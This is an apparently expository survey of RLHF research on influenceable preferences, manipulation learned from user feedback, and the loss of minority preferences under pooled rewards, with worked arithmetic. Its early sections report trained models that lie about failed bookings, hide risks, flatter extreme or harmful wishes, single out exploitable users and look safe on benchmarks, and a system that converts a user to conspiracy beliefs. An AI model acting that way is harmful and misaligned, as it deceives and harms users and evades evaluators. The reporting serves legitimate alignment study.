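*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes persuasion of this kind by adding a person who can change to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. At each step, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how they score the system's action, and the action can change the state. A system influences someone if their state develops differently than it would have without the system. The unexposed group in the anchor design is an attempt to observe how the state would have developed without that influence.

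In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur therefore does best by converting him, provided it plans at least three steps ahead. Planning only one step ahead would prevent this, but not every kind of influence. Clickbait, for example, produces an immediate reward and reduces the user's trust later.

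A fixed reward doesn't reliably protect Bob either. The system leaves him alone if developers learned his preferences before he watched the first video, but if they learned them afterwards, it keeps showing him conspiracy videos and draws him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodic retraining may not end it, because Bob, once converted, will tell the developers that he wants more. Reviewed releases have the same weakness whenever the old system has influenced the new raters.

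Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including satisfying people's initial, current and final preferences. Each one either permits undesirable influence in some example or is too cautious to be useful. The most protective objective allows an action only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this would leave the system unable to act. These are small invented examples in which the system knows exactly how people will change. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

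*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn such strategies through ordinary training. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a safety-trained model. They repeatedly had simulated users talk to the latest version and give the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then trained the model on those reactions. The conversations came from four settings.

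- In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.
- When its booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree with extreme views.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, they appeared even when only 2% of users rewarded them. The model used cues in users' background descriptions to identify that 2%, and treated the rest normally.

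Adding standard safety data did not help much as a safeguard, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, though it made the model look safer on benchmarks. Using another language model to screen out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model then stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

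Most of this is evidence of models exploiting preferences that people already have, rather than of feedback becoming biased through use. The therapy and political conversations lasted a single turn, and the users already wanted approval when the conversation began. Only the advice setting had the model change a user's action in a way that affected their later ratings, and Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

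Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because experimenting on real ones would have raised ethical problems. They argue that a strategy that works on 2% of users is dangerous even if the simulation misrepresents everyone else. They also cite a concurrent study in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in 2025 makes the concern more credible, although the company never isolated the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

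Influence is also hard to detect with anchors when the policy targets only a few people. If 2% of an exposed panel of 1,000 people reversed their choices, the share choosing a given option would move by at most 2 points, which is about the standard error of the difference between that panel and an unexposed panel of the same size. To detect the influence, the developer would need to recruit extra people from groups likely to be vulnerable, or directly examine the policy's conversations with people in those groups.

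### Preferences before and after influence

Even if the panels show that the system influenced users, with exposed users at 60% and unexposed users at 67%, the developer still has to choose which figure the reward should reflect.

Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which there is a strong reason to follow the earlier preference. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. Following the later request would respect her present choice but defeat the purpose of her first request. If the assistant has spent months easing her health worries because this made her happier with its replies, the later request looks even less trustworthy.

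Always preferring the unexposed group's judgments would discount what the exposed group has learned from the system. A student who has used a good writing tutor may come to prefer plain sentences, while students without the tutor still like ornate ones. The tutor is meant to change students' preferences in this way. Following the unexposed students' judgments would train it to write in the ornate style its own students liked before they used it.

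One response is to collect judgments later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that approval at the moment of interaction can mislead because people haven't yet seen the consequences. Someone may follow confident advice and later regret it. A delay helps when people can learn from the consequences in this way, but it won't help in Bob's case, because he doesn't become less convinced with time.

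Kanwal and Tran, who build on Carroll and colleagues' framework, would judge the process by which preferences change. They want changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on sound information and that respect limits on manipulation. Endorsement alone is too weak a test, since the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Whether a change rests on sound information is a better test, because developers can check it without relying on the judgment of the person the system has influenced.

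The developer could, for instance, find out what exposed users believe that unexposed users don't. If users now prefer output A less often because they learned that its confident style often hides errors, the developer can give the same evidence to unexposed recruits without letting them use the assistant. If the share of recruits who prefer A also falls from 67% to about 60%, the evidence is enough to explain the change, and the developer has good reason to adopt it. If the share stays at 67%, the developer should keep the 7-point shift out of the reward until people have reviewed what the assistant has been telling its users.

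## How pooling loses minority preferences, and what repeated updating adds

Raters may want different things, so a reward fitted to their pooled choices can fail some of them badly, even if every rater is alert, keeps a steady standard and has never used the assistant.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine an assistant that helps high school students with college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the assistant to leave the grant out. Most users save a little reading time, while poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

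### From a fifth of the raters to 3% of the answers

Say answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 5, with β = 1 for everyone.

The raters' choices hide most of the difference in strength. A rater in the majority picks A 73% of the time, and one in the minority picks it 0.7% of the time. A's share of the pooled choices is

0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 = 0.586.

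The reward model then learns to score A higher than B by log(0.586/0.414), or 0.35. But B's average utility is 0.2 higher than A's, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.

Training amplifies the small fitted gap until the policy almost always gives A. At λ = 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to give A or B ends up giving A 97% of the time, so the fifth of raters who want B get it in 3% of answers.

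Minority raters already choose B almost every time, so exaggerating would barely change the result. If they preferred B by 50 instead of 5, the fitted gap would only fall from 0.35 to 0.34. But if majority raters picked A every time instead of 73% of the time, the gap would rise to 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and here the majority raters have more to gain from it, even though they care less.

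The minority would have to make up 32% of the raters to bring the fitted gap to zero, but only one sixth to bring the gap in average utility to zero.

That second figure depends on comparing one person's 5 with another's 1, and people disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Choices alone can't settle the matter, because they don't separate how strong a preference is from choice sharpness (β). If the minority prefers B by only 1 but chooses with β = 5, average utility favors A by 0.6. Someone who rejects all such comparisons could still object that a fifth of the raters almost always choose B and almost never get it.

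### Why pooled rewards follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income or mood. They prove that the link between pooled rewards and the Borda count holds for data affected by hidden context. An output's Borda count here is the average probability that it beats another output. The proof assumes a finite set of outputs, pairs drawn uniformly at random, unlimited comparisons, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

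Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the argument. At the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the output with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. With only two outputs, the Borda count is each one's share of the choices, so A gets the higher score.

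A Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an output with that output's rank among the available options. However much a low-income student needs B, they can do no more than rank it first in their own ranking. This also limits the influence of fanatics, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if differences between people add independent random variation, with the same distribution, to each output's value. A small group with a strong need for one answer breaks this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

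Pooling can help a minority when the raters see a good compromise. Suppose answer C mentions the grant in one line. The majority values A at 1, C at 0.8 and B at 0, while the minority values A at 0, C at 4 and B at 5. Pooled raters choose C over A 56% of the time and C over B 61% of the time, so C has the highest Borda count and the highest reward.

A single pooled reward favours a compromise answer only if people value it highly enough, though. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which half the population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0 and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison splits evenly, so a single reward can't identify the middle answer as the compromise. If both halves valued the middle answer at 0.6, it would beat either of the others about 52% of the time.

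Real reward models are also less flexible than the theorem assumes. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed text features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The same weights must fit all the comparisons at once, so the most common or influential kinds of comparison can outweigh a unanimous judgment about an unusual pair.

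### What a single reward can't do for everyone

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower limit on how badly a pooled reward serves a distinctive group. They assume that the population consists of a fixed number of groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and that all the rewards are weighted sums of the same features. Compared with the policy that would suit a group best, the policy trained on the pooled reward falls short by at least a constant times

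ε(1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its choices are.

The proof starts by treating the pooled choice probability as an average over groups. In the Pell Grant case, the pooled 58.6% is 58 percentage points from the minority's own rate of choosing A but only 14.5 points from the majority's. The Bradley–Terry model limits how fast choice probabilities can change with the reward, so a large difference in choice probabilities implies a large difference in rewards. The KL-penalized objective has a single peak, and training on the wrong reward moves the policy away from it. The published proof sketch seems to give the square of ε(1 − η) rather than the product itself, so the direction of the result is more certain than its exact size.

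Minority preferences can also be lost when the reward reproduces people's choice probabilities exactly, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls preference collapse. The KL-penalized policy generally won't match those probabilities, because its odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(gap/λ). With a reward gap of 0.35, people choose A 58.6% of the time. If the starting odds are equal, the policy matches that rate only at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.1 it gives A 97% of the time. If the starting model gives A 99% of the time, the policy gives it 99.3% of the time even at λ = 1.

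Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus (a reward for randomness) with a weight of 1 would make the policy's probabilities proportional to exp(r), which would restore the 58.6%. But matching the pooled choices isn't the same as representing the minority. In this case, slightly more than half of the votes for B come from majority raters, who prefer A only mildly and so sometimes choose B.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility can be lost by learning from preference comparisons. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it produces. They assume that each person chooses according to an individual Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone and utilities between 0 and 1. They thereby assume that utilities can be compared across people,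 which is disputed.

Dividing the utilities in the Pell Grant case by 5 puts them on this scale, with β = 5. A's average utility is then 0.16 and B's is 0.20, so a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 0.20/0.16 = 1.25.

Much worse cases exist. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

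which is about 2.5 at β = 5. To see why, suppose 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 99% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.004. Every pair of answers then splits the pooled votes evenly, because the sigmoid flattens the minority's strong preference and hardly affects the majority's weak one. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the votes can identify it. If people gave several comparisons each, and the dataset recorded who gave them, a more elaborate method might find it.

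*Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to fitting a reward, reaches this limit. It searches for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of pooled comparisons, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues turn that win rate into a statement about utilities by bounding the sigmoid between two straight lines. The ratio of the lines' slopes gives the formula above.

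For standard RLHF without a KL limit, the same method gives an upper bound on distortion equal to the square of this expression, about 6.4 at β = 5. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. The proof uses three outputs, a, b and c. Most comparisons involve c, so the reward fits those well and gets the order of a and b wrong. The starting model almost never produces c, and the KL limit keeps it rare, so training has to choose between a and b and picks b, which only a tiny minority wants.

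So pooling can fail the majority too, though the example that shows this needs comparisons drawn from a mix of outputs very different from the starting model's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two mixes match. This gives developers a reason to collect fresh comparisons from the model they are about to train.

Low distortion is a guarantee about the average, so it doesn't protect any particular group. With only A and B available and no KL limit, Nash learning would always output A, because A wins 58.6% of the pooled comparisons.

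### Preferences that no candidate answer reveals

A rater can only choose among the answers on the screen. Someone grieving may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all the answers are secular, the dataset will record a vote for one of them.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this is likely to happen. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. One answer was a language model's default, and the researchers selected the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The main analysis used two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize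 economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People in every country varied widely. The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 language models, and in English almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of the people's scores lay within the models' range or further in the same direction. When a model produced four independent answers, as developers usually do when collecting preferences, the four included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time on average and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

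The models could produce the missing answers when asked. Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by telling a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values". Coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values.

They then tested whether models could learn each value from the resulting data. GPT-4o labeled answers to a public collection of prompts according to the value being tested, and they fine-tuned two Llama models on those labels. With independently sampled answers, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about as often as chance. With negatively correlated answers from one model, their win rates rose to about 70–90%.

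The same judge chose the labels and scored the results. On hand-labeled comparisons, it was right 86% of the time about traditional and secular values and 78% of the time about survival and self-expression. Its errors affect every sampling method, but they could inflate the win rates if the fine-tuned models learned the judge's mistakes.

In each test, all the labels also favored a single value. The gain therefore shows that training can learn a preference once the candidate answers reveal it, but not what happens when 20% of the labels favor one value and 80% favor its opposite. Pooling those labels could still give the minority its preferred answer only 3% of the time.

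Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset records which annotator made each choice, with a median of 67 comparisons per person, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore study disagreement directly instead of treating it as noise.

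### When badly served users leave

If the developer refits the reward on users' feedback, low-income students who never hear about the grant may give up on the assistant. If they start as 20 of 100 users and the other 80 stay, their share of feedback falls from 20% to about 10% once 11 of them have left. If a fifth of the remaining low-income students left after each update, this would take four updates.

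The pooled share choosing A then rises from 58.6% to 65.9%, and the fitted gap grows from 0.35 to 0.66. At λ = 0.1, the policy gives B about once in 700 answers instead of once in 34, so the remaining minority users have more reason to leave.

The departures also remove the evidence of harm. Among the people who remain, average utility favors A by 0.4 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5), so a survey of current users would support the assistant's decision to drop the grant.

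Updating can hide a minority's preferences even if no raters leave. Suppose raters compare two independent samples from the current policy. At the start, half of the pairs contain both A and B. When the policy gives A 97% of the time, fewer than 6% contain both. Later still, only 28 pairs in 10,000 would contain both, and minority raters would judge about three of them. The developer could prevent this by including answers that the policy has stopped giving.

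This arithmetic describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. The correlation between early hearts and continued use of Meta's chatbot is consistent with the first step, but it doesn't show that dissatisfaction drove people away or that those who left shared a minority preference.

Unhappy users might also complain more. If the 20% rated answers twice as often as everyone else, they would supply a third of the feedback, and the fitted gap would shift to 0.04 in B's favor. A developer therefore needs to track both who stays and who gives feedback.

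Chakraborty and colleagues provide evidence that a reward model predicts a group's choices less accurately when that group supplies a smaller share of the feedback. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, trained a single reward model on various mixtures of the two groups' feedback, and tested how well it predicted each group's choices. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

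| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss occurs by the time the other group outnumbers it two to one. By 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. But the weighted accuracy drops only temporarily at 2:1, then recovers and ends slightly higher than at 1:1. A developer who tested each new reward model on feedback from current users would see a temporary drop but no lasting decline.

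A fixed reward would keep the gap at 0.35 as people left, which would stop the loss from growing but wouldn't help the students who already get the wrong answer. Keeping old comparisons in the training data has a similar effect, since an old batch with a 20% minority and an equally large new batch with a 10% minority give a gap of 0.50. Discounting older data helps when the public has changed its mind, but it would also make the departures take effect faster.

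### Detecting disagreement in pooled data

A developer has to notice that people disagree before choosing a remedy. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and measured how much of the variation in scores depends on the answer itself. The result was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. This drop revealed the mixture even though the model was not given the standard each rater had used.

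The range can also guide training. An ordinary reward model fitted to the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat safety training. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its estimated range lowered that to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method penalizes answers that some raters would strongly dislike, so it could also protect a minority, but it could suppress a useful answer because a few people hate it.

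### Reweighting and quotas

If the developer knows which users belong to the minority, it can give their votes more weight. When a group that should supply 20% of the feedback supplies only 10%, giving each of its votes a weight of 2.25 brings the fitted gap back to 0.35 but reduces the effective sample size by about a tenth. If the group's share has shrunk to 1%, each of its votes needs a weight of about 25, so a few careless ones could change the reward for everybody. The effective sample size of 100 comparisons then falls to about 22.

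Reweighting also assumes that the people who stayed resemble those who left, but the students who need the grant most may have left first. If those who remain prefer B by only 2, the reweighted gap is 0.44 instead of 0.35.

Quotas avoid this problem if the developer recruits raters from the whole intended population, including people who have stopped using the product. Recruiting raters costs more than collecting user feedback, which is free. Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Quotas by age, gender and ethnicity may also miss the groups that matter, just as models of demographic groups in the jury-learning study missed most of what distinguished individual raters.

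Neither remedy is enough if it only restores the minority to its true share of the population. With the minority at 20%, the pooled reward still leads the policy to give A 97% of the time. The developer could count minority votes for more than their share, and a weight of 1.9 each would produce a tie. But choosing that weight means deciding how much the minority's preference should count, so the developer should do so openly.

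### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the policy to maximize the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest reward. If the dataset doesn't record groups, their method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps. With two simulated groups, it sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. A small community whose members differ among themselves would be harder to find.

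In tests on three pairs of simulated groups, Chakraborty and colleagues compared this method with a single reward trained on a 10:1 mixture. The minority's win rate against the original model rose from 45–46% to 56–60%. The majority's win rate was at most about 1 point below the best result from any single reward. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the majority's small loss is uncertain. The minority's gain is more convincing because it appeared in all three tests.

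Pooling should do little harm when one answer can satisfy both groups. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, so a short positive review satisfies both. In the Pell Grant case, every answer that helps one group disappoints the other. The table shows what different rules would do, with each group's less preferred answer valued at 0. Only the pooled reward includes a KL penalty.

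| Rule | Share of answers that are A | Majority's average utility | Minority's average utility | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, λ = 0.1 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Maximize the worst-off group's utility | 83% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Maximize the product of everyone's utilities | 80% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Maximize average utility | 0% | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

Group size doesn't matter under the worst-off rule. A group of 1% would get B as often as a group of 20%, so someone has to decide which groups count. Zhong and colleagues analyze all three explicit rules, and they take the list of groups and the acceptability of their preferences as given.

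The worst-off rule also depends on the scale of each group's utilities. If the minority preferred B by 1 instead of 5, it would get B half the time instead of 17%, because it would need B more often to reach the same utility as the majority. A group could therefore gain by understating how much its preferred answers help it. Maximizing the product of the groups' utilities (known as Nash welfare) doesn't depend on scale, but like the worst-off rule it needs a natural zero, which Bradley–Terry rewards lack.

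### Giving different groups different answers

If the assistant can give A to the majority and B to the minority, both groups get the option they prefer, and average utility would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, well above the best result in the table. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that takes a user's group memberships into account, even when the groups overlap. With enough data, each group gets the distortion limit that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population.

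They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the utility that the best single mix of coffees could have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

The method requires information about users' groups both in training and when the model answers them. A student might have to reveal a low family income before hearing about the grant. The method also can't help with decisions that must be the same for everyone, and on political questions it could lead the model to give each group only answers that match what that group already believes.

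The guaranteed error for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group that makes up 5% of users needs a total dataset four times as large as one that makes up 20% to get the same guarantee. With four possible answers, five groups and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 200,000 comparisons from a group, all on one prompt, to ensure that no fixed alternative would beat the policy by more than 55% to 45%. The coffee experiment suggests that far fewer can be enough in practice, but a group that has supplied only a few dozen will need other people's data to supplement its own.

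## Whether hierarchical Bayesian models can recover a community's preferences

A hierarchical Bayesian model supplements a small community's data with everyone else's. It treats each community as a draw from a population of communities and estimates how much communities usually differ. A community's estimate stays near the population average when it has supplied only a few judgments, and moves towards the community's own choices as judgments accumulate. This reduces error for most communities, but it pulls the estimates for small communities with unusual preferences towards the majority, and pooling already serves those communities worst.

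### A model with three levels

Take one pair of outputs, A and B, and let gᵢ be the reward gap in A's favor for rater i, with choice sharpness β set to 1. The model describes the population of communities, the raters within each community and the choices each rater makes:

θₖ ~ Normal(μ, τ²) for each community k,

gᵢ ~ Normal(θₖ, κ²) for each rater i in community k,

P(rater i chooses A) = σ(gᵢ).

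Normal(a, b) is the bell curve with mean a and variance b. The average community has a gap of μ, communities vary around it with variance τ², and members vary around their community's average with variance κ².

A fully Bayesian model also assigns μ, τ² and κ² prior distributions, which describe their plausible values before any data arrive. It combines these with the recorded choices to produce a posterior, a probability distribution for each unknown. Empirical Bayes methods instead compute a single estimate of τ² and treat it as exact.

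A model of preferences between one pair of outputs can't score new outputs. A developer can score them by describing each rater with weights on shared reward components, as Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment does, and modeling every weight at these three levels.

### How far an estimate shrinks

Suppose n independent judgments from a community give an estimate ȳ of its gap, and each judgment has a noise variance of σ². (Without brackets, σ² is a variance; σ(z) is still the sigmoid.) The most plausible gap θ lies close to both ȳ and μ, so it minimizes

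(θ − ȳ)² / (σ²/n) + (θ − μ)² / τ².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

θ = ωȳ + (1 − ω)μ, where ω = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The shrinkage weight ω is the share of the estimate that comes from the community's own data. The formula is exact for normally distributed data and approximate for choices. For close calls, 4 is a reasonable value of σ², because one choice between evenly matched outputs gives p(1 − p) = 0.25 units of information about the gap, and the variance is the inverse of that.

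With τ² = 0.25, ω is 0.38 after 10 judgments and 0.86 after 100. If a community's true value is 1.0 from the population average, its expected estimate is therefore 0.38 from that average after 10 judgments and 0.86 after 100. The community's own data and the population average get equal weight at n = σ²/τ², which is 16 judgments here.

Shrinkage can reverse a community's estimated preference. Suppose the average community prefers A by 0.5 and the community being modeled prefers B by 0.5. After ten judgments, the expected estimate still favors A, by 0.12. At λ = 0.1, an initially indifferent policy trained on that estimate would favor A by about 3 to 1, whereas one trained on the community's true preference would favor B by about 148 to 1. After 100 judgments, the expected estimate favors B by 0.36, and a policy trained on it would favor B by about 37 to 1.

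Judgments from the same person are not independent evidence about the community. If m raters each make s judgments, the variance of ȳ is

κ²/m + σ²/(ms).

With κ² = 1, ω is 0.64 when ten raters each make ten judgments and 0.83 when 100 raters each make one. More judgments from the same ten raters can't raise ω above 0.71, because the developer has still heard from only ten members of the community.

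### Which communities lose

With ten independent judgments per community, the average squared error is 0.40 if the developer estimates each community's preference from its own data alone and 0.25 if they use the population average for every community. Shrinking each community's estimate toward the population average lowers the error to 0.15. But for a community whose preference is 1.0 from the average, shrinkage gives an expected squared error of 0.44, slightly worse than the 0.40 from using its own data alone.

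In general, a community would do better with its own data if its distance from the average exceeds

√(2τ² + σ²/n).

That is 0.95 in this example, and about 6% of communities lie further out. Nobody can reliably identify them in advance, because after ten judgments an ordinary community with noisy data can look just as unusual.

Shrunken estimates also make communities look more alike than they are, because their variance, ωτ², is smaller than the true variance, τ². Among 1,000 communities, about 46 would truly lie more than 1.0 from the overall average. With ten judgments per community, the communities' own averages would put about 215 that far out, because noise exaggerates differences, and the shrunken estimates would put about one there. A developer who looked only at the shrunken estimates could conclude that almost no community needs special attention.

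The missing variance, (1 − ω)τ², is in the uncertainty around each estimate, so a developer who keeps the full posteriors can recover it. Suppose the community that prefers B by 0.5 gives ten judgments that match its true gap exactly. Its posterior has a mean of 0.12 in A's favor and a standard deviation of 0.39, which leaves a 38% chance that the community prefers B. That chance is a reason to ask more people, but a developer who saw only the mean might think the community mildly agrees with the majority.

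A prior with heavier tails allows for a few very unusual communities. For example, 90% of communities could come from a distribution with variance 0.1 and 10% from one with variance 1.6, which keeps the overall variance at 0.25. With ten judgments, the two priors give these estimates:

| Distance from the average in the community's own data | Estimated distance, normal prior | Estimated distance, heavier-tailed prior |
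|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| 3.0 | 1.15 | 2.36 |

The heavier-tailed prior improves estimates for the most extreme communities but pulls estimates for moderately unusual ones closer to the average. Under this prior, most communities are similar, so the model fits moderate differences as noise.

Oversampling is more dependable because it adds information about the community itself. In this example, raising ω to 0.9 takes 144 independent judgments from the community. If the community supplies 1% of the feedback, the developer would need a random sample of 14,400 judgments to get those 144, but could collect them directly by recruiting community members.

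The developer also has to estimate τ². A common empirical Bayes method takes the variance of the communities' own estimates, subtracts the average variance due to noise, and replaces a negative result with zero. With five communities and ten judgments from each, this gives zero about 35% of the time even though the true value is 0.25. Every community then gets the same pooled estimate. A fully Bayesian model avoids this by averaging over plausible values of τ², but with five communities the result depends heavily on the prior for τ².

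### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

If nobody has recorded which community each rater belongs to, the model must infer this from the raters' choices. Some datasets make this impossible, however large they are.

Suppose each anonymous rater compares A with B once. They will choose A 50% of the time if half prefer A and half prefer B by the same amount, but also if everyone is indifferent. A Bayesian model will still produce a posterior for how divided the raters are, but that posterior will be the same as the prior.

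A second judgment from each rater would separate the two cases. Raters from the opposed halves would give the same answer twice 79% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent raters, provided they don't answer from memory. If the total number of judgments stays the same, precision falls only slightly. In the earlier example, two judgments from each of 50 raters give ω = 0.81, compared with 0.83 for one from each of 100. The developer must record which judgments came from the same person, as the Community Alignment dataset does.

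More outputs can also help. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a population of two groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. It proves that, with at least five outputs and unlimited comparisons, single anonymous judgments almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes, though not which group is which.

Counting equations suggests why five outputs are needed. With m outputs, the data provide m(m − 1)/2 choice rates. There are 2m − 1 unknowns: m − 1 scores for each of the two groups, and the share of raters in one group. Four outputs give six rates for seven unknowns, while five give ten rates for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof needs algebraic geometry to rule out other solutions.

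"Almost always" excludes some cases that matter in practice. In one population, half the raters love answers 1 and 2 and the other half hate both. In another, half love answer 1 and hate answer 2, and the other half do the reverse. If all these feelings are equally strong and everyone is neutral about the remaining answers, every pair splits evenly in both populations, so the data can't show whether people who like answer 1 also like answer 2. Such exact symmetry is unlikely, but recovering the preferences of a nearly symmetrical population could require an enormous dataset.

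Zhang and colleagues' result also assumes exactly two groups. They leave the case of three or more groups as an open problem, and Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley–Terry models as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Chidambaram and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a broader range of possible preferences. They show that binary comparisons, even from infinitely many raters, are not enough in general to identify how preferences vary across a population, while rankings of three answers are enough under their assumptions. For example, if half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. The full rankings distinguish the two cases, because only two of the six possible orders appear in the first, while all six are equally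 common in the second. A ranking of three records several preferences from the same person, which separate anonymous pairs don't.

If the dataset records who made each comparison, a developer can group raters directly. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) first computes each rater's wins minus losses for every item. With 1,000 items, this reduces each rater's 499,500 possible comparisons to 1,000 numbers and removes much of the noise. It then clusters raters with similar results and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each cluster.

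They prove that this recovers almost all raters' preferences when the number of comparisons per cluster is on the order of

r · max(m, n) · log m · (log n)²,

for r clusters, m items and n raters. This shows how the requirement grows, but it is no use as a budget. With two clusters, 1,000 items and 1,000 raters, the constants in their clustering theorem would require about 340,000 comparisons from each rater, or two-thirds of all possible pairs. The analysis also assumes that clusters are equal in size and that everyone in a cluster has identical preferences, so it provides no guarantee for a small, varied community.

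### Demographic differences in safety ratings

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) fitted Bayesian multilevel models to ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The 252 raters came from the United States and India, and 60 to 104 of them rated each conversation. The researchers counted a rater's overall rating of a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "unsafe" to any of the safety questions about it.

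The model assumes that each rater has an underlying level of concern about each conversation:

concern = rater effect + conversation effect + demographic effects + noise.

The model estimates two thresholds that divide concern into ratings of safe, unsure and unsafe. In the "intersectional" version, the effect of ethnicity can vary with gender, age, education and the phase of data collection.

The model estimates the spread of the effects of individual raters and conversations, but Homan and colleagues describe a wide, fixed prior for the demographic effects. The model therefore shrinks individual raters towards what their demographics predict, but it does not estimate a τ² for communities or shrink communities towards each other.

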